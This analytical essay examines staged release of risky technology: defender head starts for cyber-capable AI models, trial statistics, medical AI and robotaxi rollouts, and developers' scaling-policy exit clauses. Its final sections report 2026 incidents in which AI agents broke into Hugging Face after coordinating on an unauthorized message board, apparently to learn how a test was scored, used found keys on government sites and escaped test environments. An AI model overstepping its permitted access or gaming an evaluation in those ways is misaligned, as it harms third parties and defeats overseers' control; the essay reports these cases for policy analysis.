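Each extra month of head start for defenders reduces the risk by less, which limits how long the head start should be. Suppose a bank's software has 16 flaws that the new model could find, and the bank repairs half of the remaining flaws each month it has the model. Once attackers get the model, they have a 5% chance of finding each flaw that remains, and they need only one to break in. The chance of a break-in is 56% if the bank and the attackers get the model on the same day, 34% if the bank gets it one month earlier, 19% if two months earlier, and 10% if three.

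Each month of waiting also deprives everyone else of the model. If that harms society as much as a 12-point rise in the chance of a break-in, the developer should wait two months, because a third would lower the chance by only 9 points. If a month's delay harms society more than a 22-point rise would, immediate release is best. If the danger left after any realistic head start is greater than the model's total benefit, the developer should withhold it.

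The bank also has to use the head start to repair flaws. If its customers would bear most of the loss from a break-in, it might repair only a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, and the chance of a break-in after two months would be 37% instead of 19%. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this connection between the length of the head start and the bank's liability, meaning the share of the harm it has to pay for.

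Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even when the bank has some head start. Attackers who expect the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry to find a flaw before it is fixed. The bank then has to spend more to achieve the same reduction in risk, and the extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents.

Attackers without the model can't hurry in this way. A longer head start lets the bank make more repairs before they begin, so its liability should be at least as high as under a shorter one. If the head start is long enough, the bank should pay for all of the harm. But Gans finds that a shorter head start with weaker liability can be best when wider access is very valuable. If AI speeds up searching for both sides, staged access is best in more situations, though the head start need not get longer.

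These results apply when the software has few openings for attack to begin with and the defender responds to the threat of paying damages. A bank fits that description better than the volunteers behind an open-source project, who would probably respond to liability by giving up. Money and staff would help the volunteers more.

### When comparable models spread

A developer doesn't fully control how long its head start lasts, since a rival can end it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Project Glasswing's launch. It scored 40.7 on a test of writing exploits, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The public therefore quickly got some of the same ability, though OpenAI restricted the most dangerous uses.

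Models with published weights matter more, because users can remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best of these models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 appeared in June. Aspen Digital, a technology program of the Aspen Institute, reports that Kimi K3 beat it in July but still performed well below the leading models in official tests.

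The Chinese company Moonshot AI narrowed the gap further when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after Glasswing's launch. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in three new simulated attacks. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was therefore about right, and defenders got somewhat more time than the 168 days Landolt and colleagues calculated.

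Once the weights came out, Anthropic's restrictions could no longer keep this level of skill from a determined attacker. Defenders outside Glasswing gained a powerful tool, but attackers could now use it to search for flaws that open-source maintainers had not yet fixed. It is too early to know whether defenders or attackers benefited more. Mosk's records end in October, before the release.

### What a clean trial can prove

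Anthropic made general release of Mythos-level skills conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to interfere with legitimate work. That is a reasonable goal, but outsiders can't tell when a developer has met it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes basing a government's power to block or reverse releases on outside tests, though someone would still have to define what counts as passing. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

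A release criterion is easier to check when it is a number. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model causes a harmful failure in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, so a trial of n uses without a failure gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The developer would therefore need about 300,000 uses without a failure. For the 60 children in the triage trial, 3/60 gives the upper limit of 5%.

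To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 uses without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470,000 uses. A model that passes could still fail about 100 times a day once people use it 10 million times a day.

Going straight from the trial to the public would therefore be a large gamble. The table shows a more gradual plan, in which each stage lasts 30 days and has ten times as many uses as the one before.

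| Stage | Uses per day | Uses in 30 days | Highest failure rate consistent with a clean stage | Failures per day at that rate in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Wider trial | 100,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Limited public release | 1 million | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| General release | 10 million | 300 million | 1 in 100 million | – |

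At each stage, the evidence indicates that the next stage will probably have no more than about one failure a day. Without the intermediate stages, the first group would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to use the model 30 million times.

The calculation works only if the developer notices every failure and the uses are independent. A thousand people asking for the same recipe provide much less evidence than a thousand people with different problems. The calculation is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers keep trying until something works, rather than picking requests at random, and then tell others how to do it. A better criterion for this risk would be how long skilled testers try without getting past the safeguards.

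Chosen users may also behave differently from the public. Glasswing's partners were mostly large organizations with professional security teams and a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Suppose 1 in 1,000 public requests is of a kind the partners never make, and the model fails on 1% of those. Those requests alone would cause 1 failure per 100,000 public requests, and the partners' use would not reveal it, no matter how many requests they made.

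The developer can reduce this problem by deliberately choosing some early users who differ from the rest, including beginners, people who write in less common languages and testers assigned to misuse the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them. Users who depend on the developer for access may also keep quiet about embarrassing results, and a board could protect their access.

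### Watching for harm and taking the model back

Before each stage, a developer has to decide what would make it stop the release. In the wider trial above, a failure rate at the limit would produce one failure a day on average. Four or more would occur on only about one day in fifty, so four failures in a day would be a sensible reason to pause and investigate. A single failure that could kill people should be enough. A manager who sets these numbers in advance is less likely to explain away bad news when a launch date is near.

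A developer needs records of how people use a model to notice misuse. Anthropic, for example, keeps 30 days of data from users of its Mythos models by default so that it can look for abuse. Records alone don't show what a user intends, because someone preparing to attack a network begins in much the same way as someone testing its defenses. Developers therefore have reason to check users' identities and purposes before granting access, and to start with few enough users that staff can investigate suspicious cases individually.

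A government, rather than the developer, may stop a release. In 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations with the government's approval. The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model even after customers have begun to rely on it, but defenders also lost access. A withdrawal plan should therefore give users another way to finish urgent repairs, perhaps an older model, and specify who can restore access and on what evidence.

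### Small steps or large ones

A developer can also give the public a slightly better model every few weeks instead of a much better one every year. If something goes wrong after a small step, the cause is probably one of a few recent changes, and users can go back to the previous version. People also have time to adapt. A developer that waits a year can test longer, but its testers have to guess how people will use abilities that nobody has had before.

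Small steps make it easy to overlook a gradual increase in danger. Suppose a developer lets each new model be up to 20% more useful to criminals than the last. After five releases, the model could be about 2.5 times as useful to them, even though every release stayed within the limit. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline avoids this.

Frequent releases also limit what a trial can show. OpenAI's five releases after GPT-5 came 52 days apart on average. In that time, a trial with 10,000 uses a day can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 170,000, but it can't reveal effects that take months to appear. Medical trials often follow patients for much longer, as the next section describes.

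If each new model is only a small step up from the last, a staged release for every one may not be worthwhile. An attacker gains little from a model that is barely better than one already available, so defenders hardly need a head start. In Landolt and colleagues' simulations, a head start reduced attacks by 14% for the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and by 23% for the larger step to Mythos Preview. A developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error and monitors its users well needs stages even less. But developers do not yet do all of this reliably, and a narrow first release gives them another chance to catch what their tests missed.

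It can be hard to tell beforehand which model updates are minor. In one AISI simulation of an attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, only six more than Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer could release minor updates quickly by default and use a staged release whenever a model can do something dangerous that no public model can.

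### Who has to wait

Anthropic had a good reason to favor powerful organizations. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, customers who never had access to the model are safer too.

Those left out still have a reasonable complaint. All of the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese and Russian companies, so people who own a Huawei router got less protection than people who own a Cisco one. Most of those Huawei owners had no part in any conflict between governments. Small firms face the same criminals as large ones but had weaker tools to defend themselves.

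Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, suddenly had to compete with companies that had a much better model. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing group's software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other software and stayed as active as before. The shift may have benefited users of that other software. Mosk counted reports, not income, so some researchers may have earned less.

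CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that policymakers should assume capable attackers will eventually get such models, and should ask whether defenders can get them too. This argument is strong against a long period of exclusive access but weaker against a short one, which can give defenders time to finish repairs before an attack. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools; about 200 organizations had them at the time.

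The program the company opened in October partly answers the complaint, since security teams can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation. But a small clinic with no security team still has no one to apply for it. The company also still chooses who gets in, though it has suggested that an independent body might ideally run such work in the medium term. Until such a body exists, a developer can publish its conditions for joining and a date by which it will widen access or explain why not, so that those left out know how long they have to manage with weaker tools.

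## Introducing AI in steps in medicine and driving

Medicine and driving show how staged release works when mistakes can injure people. Drug companies run small trials before large ones, and robotaxi companies usually begin with a human behind the wheel. An AI tool for patients can go through five steps, each of which tests something the earlier ones did not.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
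|---|---|---|
| Testing on past records | Whether the model recognizes a condition in old data | Whether it works on new patients at another hospital |
| Silent running beside clinicians | Whether it works on live data | How clinicians respond to its advice |
| Supervised use at a few sites | Common dangers, confusion and delays | Rare harms, or what happens without the supervisor |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better than similar patients without the tool | Very rare or slow harms |
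| Wider use with monitoring | Rare harms and changes over time | What would have happened without the tool, unless some clinics still lack it |

### Past records and the Epic sepsis model

Testing on past records is inexpensive and can't hurt anyone. Developers keep some old cases out of the training data and check how well the model predicts them. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss.

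Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly, so an early warning could save lives. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alarms were correct.

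Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients first. But a hospital can't do that without running its own tests, and many had not run any. Other outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The same product could be useful in one hospital and no better than chance in another.

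Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports much better AUCs, between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version still raises many false alarms, partly because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. The model correctly clears 90% of the patients without sepsis, but about 70% of its alarms are false. Nurses who hear such alarms all day may stop responding to them, and testing a model on old records can't show whether that will happen.

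### Silent running

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on past images to 0.50 on new patients, and it flagged all 523 of the new patients' kidneys as blocked, although 387 were not.

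The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was the image format. The model had learned from JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.91.

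The original test could not have revealed this problem because all its images were in the old format. In the second trial, the model detected 97% of the blocked kidneys, but by my calculation about four in five of the kidneys it flagged were not blocked, so a doctor would still need other tests before operating.

A silent trial might also have exposed the weakness in Epic's first model, which used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue. A hospital could have compared the time of each alarm with the time a doctor began treatment. British hospitals took a similar precaution with an AI system for chest X-rays. At first, they hid its results from radiologists and used those results to choose the system's settings (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no standard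 method, so a hospital that reports one may have checked far less than the Toronto team did.

### A doctor watching every conversation

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In simulated consultations with actors, it did as well as doctors and sometimes better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, shortly before their urgent care appointments.

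A doctor watched every chat live and could interrupt for four reasons set in advance: a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress over the AI, possible clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. No doctor had to interrupt. But with only 100 chats, the true rate of interruptions could still be about 3%. The study also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The doctors corrected AMIE's mistakes with the patient after each chat, so a chat without an interruption could still contain an error.

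AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value for money. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the staff could examine patients and had received AMIE's notes. Still, AMIE outperformed doctors in some of the simulations but not in the clinic.

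### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but can reject the advice.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits handled by 106 clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic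 errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

Penda had to change both the tool and its rollout to get these results. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but at first clinicians often ignored it. AI Consult also ran in the background for clinicians who couldn't see its advice, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits.

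Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the advice often arrived too late. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Penda also reduced unnecessary alerts, such as those for tests its clinics couldn't do. In March it began personal coaching, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

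In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which could be chance. Coaching, faster software and practice may all have contributed to the later improvement, and the study can't separate their effects. The first month's result is still useful for planning a rollout, because a hospital that stopped then might have concluded that the tool was useless.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A more serious limitation is that the doctors rated written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. About a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could be due to chance.

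### Better notes, but not clearly better health

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial of the same tool's effect on patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. AI Consult may therefore help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. A small benefit could be worth having, since the AI model cost only four cents per patient.

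Experts again gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had the tool. Reviewers didn't blame the tool for any of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial, but detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also followed patients for only two weeks, and a missed cancer would seldom show up in that time. Drug trials often follow patients for months or years.

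*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why better notes may not lead to better health. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading comments from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient and later judged both plans without knowing which was the revised one. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show that the revised plans detected more disease.

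A language model can make a plan more consistent with the notes, but it can't account for a symptom the health worker never wrote down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved only slightly. Written test cases don't reveal this problem because someone has already selected the relevant facts. People who consult AI directly may not benefit either. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as a web search.

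Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o did in Nairobi, but a hospital would still have to find out whether its staff use that advice well.

### Monitoring after the trial

Even close monitoring can miss harm if the reviewers are too lenient. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a later review of 1,469 records, in which a panel of doctors found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. If the true rate was 7.8%, a check of 100 cases would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding none. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool or its use had changed. Either way, a clinic should not rely only on its own staff to judge its tool's safety.

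Reviewing individual cases can uncover problems that don't show up in averages. An infant with low oxygen died during the first month of the 2025 Penda study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts, but the software did not yet display alerts reliably, so the clinician may never have seen them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adjust or retire AI models in routine use.

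### Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxi companies also expand in steps. In a new city, Waymo typically begins with a human behind the wheel, then lets employees ride without one, and later accepts public riders. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but kept a waiting list in San Francisco until 2024.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, tried to grow faster. General Motors hoped Cruise would earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. Cruise agreed to the state's request to halve its fleet in the city but continued to expand elsewhere.

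On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff played regulators a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

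One crash can't show that Cruise's technology was worse than Waymo's, and a human driver caused the first impact. But Cruise had expanded to several cities with cars that had the same flaw, so it had to recall all 950. Its failure to disclose the dragging did even more damage, because regulators depend on a company's own account when they decide whether it is ready for the next step, and they could no longer rely on Cruise's.

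### How safe Waymo's cars are

*Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo had 0.41 crashes with injuries per million miles, 85% fewer than the estimated 2.80 for human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 38 times as far. The table gives its latest figures, which count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

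| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports of crashes in the same areas. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall difference would still be about 74%.

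The result for a particular city depends heavily on the human benchmark, which varies much more than Waymo's own rate. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would fall from 90% to 73% if human drivers there were as safe as those in Los Angeles. The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published its own study in July 2026. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) called Austin an exception, although Waymo's own data show a large reduction in injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in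 *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those on human drivers. I think the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Growth can make a safe service look dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A regulator should judge the cars by the rate, but a city also needs to know the total because it has to send ambulances.

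### The case against waiting for nearly perfect cars

While companies test driverless cars, human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND estimated how many lives might be lost by waiting for the cars to become safer. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model covers 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve.

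Allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for them to improve further in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over the long term (Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*). It could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Kalra as saying that waiting for flawless cars makes "the perfect" an enemy of "the good".

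Early driverless cars save few lives unless they improve. Suppose 7,000 people a year would die on trips that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 700 lives a year, or 7,000 over ten years. If the cars improved steadily from 10% to 90% safer during that time, they would save about 35,000. Allowing the cars early is especially valuable if driving on public roads makes them improve.

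The argument is sound if the cars are safer, but a 10% advantage is hard to confirm. American drivers kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles. By my calculation, a company would need about 20 billion miles of driving to show from deaths alone that its cars are 10% safer. Injury crashes are more common, so about 65 million miles could be enough if injury crashes are a good guide to deaths. A regulator applying the 10% rule before wide release would have to rely on injury crashes, simulations or tests with a human behind the wheel.

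Events since 2017 have not really tested the 10% rule. Waymo's cars already had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers when their driverless mileage was still small, so the company never had to choose between releasing slightly safer cars and waiting. Its advantage has not grown with experience either, going from 85% in 2023 to 82% in 2026, though Waymo may have moved to harder streets, since the benchmark crash rate for human drivers rose by a third. Adoption has also been slow. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

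Kalra and Groves' warning about delay is persuasive for cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be. If the company's figures hold, preventing its cars from driving another billion miles on similar streets would lead to about 3,100 more crashes with injuries. But Cruise shows that a company may lose its permits if it expands before it can handle a serious crash, and the public then misses out on any safety benefit its cars would have brought.

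### When human review exists only on paper

Having a person check the AI's work may be a weak safeguard even without pressure to hurry, though hospitals often justify an early release by promising such checks. In Kano, researchers trained health workers to treat the model's advice as possibly wrong and adopt only what they agreed with. The workers followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the review of the early Kenyan tool, 67 harmful recommendations ended up in clinicians' final notes.

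Good checking also takes time. In the 2025 Penda study, a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was largest when the tool responded many times. At those rates, a clinician could see about 29 patients in an eight-hour shift instead of 37. If a manager bought the tool to increase efficiency and still expected 37 patients, clinicians would have to dismiss alerts to keep up, even if the clinic's policy required them to review every one.

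The triage assistant creates the same temptation. Suppose 24 patients arrive at the emergency department each hour. A nurse needs five minutes to assess each one, so the hospital needs two nurses. After buying the assistant, the hospital keeps only one nurse to check its rankings. That nurse has two and a half minutes per patient and will have to accept many rankings without really checking them, though every ranking will still have a nurse's name on it.

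In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona. Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one, and the operator was looking at a phone shortly before the crash. A second person might not have prevented the crash, but Uber had left the safety of the test to one person doing a monotonous job.

A hospital can test whether its review works by adding made-up patients whose rankings are deliberately wrong to a training session and counting how many errors the nurses catch at their normal speed. If they miss many, the hospital needs more nurses or a lower target before it gives the assistant more patients.

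### Signs that a rollout should stop or go back

A change in the conditions of use is a reason to return to silent running, even if nothing has gone wrong. New scanners, a new model version or a different patient group can make earlier results unreliable. The equivalent for a robotaxi company is putting a human back behind the wheel when it enters a city with unfamiliar roads or weather.

Staff behavior can reveal trouble before patients get hurt. If clinicians with a tool act the same as those without it, as in Penda's first month, the hospital should fix the tool or the training before adding more clinics. If they start approving nearly everything within seconds, human review has probably stopped working, and the hospital should reduce the number of patients per clinician or stop using the tool for decisions that need a real check.

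Managers should also check the results for each place and group separately, since a good average can hide a dangerous exception. Waymo's injury rates were already far below those of human drivers when its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin in 2025, and the company had to recall its software.

If the tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury, its use should stop wherever the same fault could occur until investigators understand the cause. The rollout should also stop if the company withholds evidence or can't reconstruct what happened, because then nobody can judge whether the next step is safe. When the Toronto team's model failed, the researchers knew which images it had misread. They went back to the old data, fixed the file format and ran a second silent trial before any doctor had used a prediction to treat a child.

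## Holding back a model that is ready to sell

A hospital that returns to silent running loses little, because its clinicians can keep working as before. An AI company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue every day, and some customers may move to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised in writing to hold back a model that is too dangerous, but both promises have exit clauses.

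### Promises and exit clauses

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to adding stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pausing training if the safeguards fell behind. The first exit clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

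In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to its safety commitments. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still promised to delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," as quoted by Axios. Earlier versions let Anthropic relax only if somebody else was reckless. The delay can now end because a rival has caught up, even if that rival is careful, although Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts.

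The new condition limits how long Anthropic is obliged to delay. Suppose it is ten weeks ahead and considers a lead of less than four weeks insignificant. If it stops development while its closest rival continues, it is free to resume after six weeks. If it considers anything under three months insignificant, it never has to wait. The second case is realistic, since public models have recently led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead, and it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, the leader was only as careful as its lead allowed, and the February policy comes close to making that a rule.

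Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose the strong models it needs for safety research. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, such as defenses against a determined government's hackers. Looser promises can still be useful as trials. If several companies voluntarily adopt a safeguard, legislators can see that it works and require it of everyone.

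Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His complaint doesn't refute Anthropic's reasoning about what to do once a race is under way. But the revised promise is weakest when rivals are close, which is also when there is the most commercial pressure to release.

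OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company revised in April 2025, says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

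The reasoning behind this clause is that if criminals can already get help from one unprotected model, refusing them the same help from another prevents little harm. That is often true, but it lets every company lower its safeguards until they are just above those of the least careful one. The reasoning also applies only to misuse. Suppose a company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers on their own) have a 2% chance each month of breaking into somebody else's network. If a rival releases agents with the same risk, the first company's break-in would be just as harmful, and the monthly chance of at least one break-in would rise to about 4%.

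### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released.

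Other incidents did less damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described two from the same summer. At the Department of Education, OpenAI agents found developer keys and used them to get data, but they collected only public information. Agents working with the Securities and Exchange Commission's website found freely available information and then, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI's agents also accessed Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials.

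*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in one of Anthropic's own incidents. Johnson also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments.

In most of these cases, the agents went beyond what they were supposed to do to complete a task, and no criminal was misusing the product. Keeping such a model off the market therefore removes only part of the danger, because the model can do the same thing during the company's own tests and research.

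OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in July and moved resources to safety work. Anthropic's response was narrower. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. For several weeks it also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic disclosed this in early September, when it had already resumed most of the training. A pause that a company reveals afterwards can still prevent accidents, but it can't encourage a rival to slow down at the same time.

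### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Condon reported no test result or date that would end the pause.

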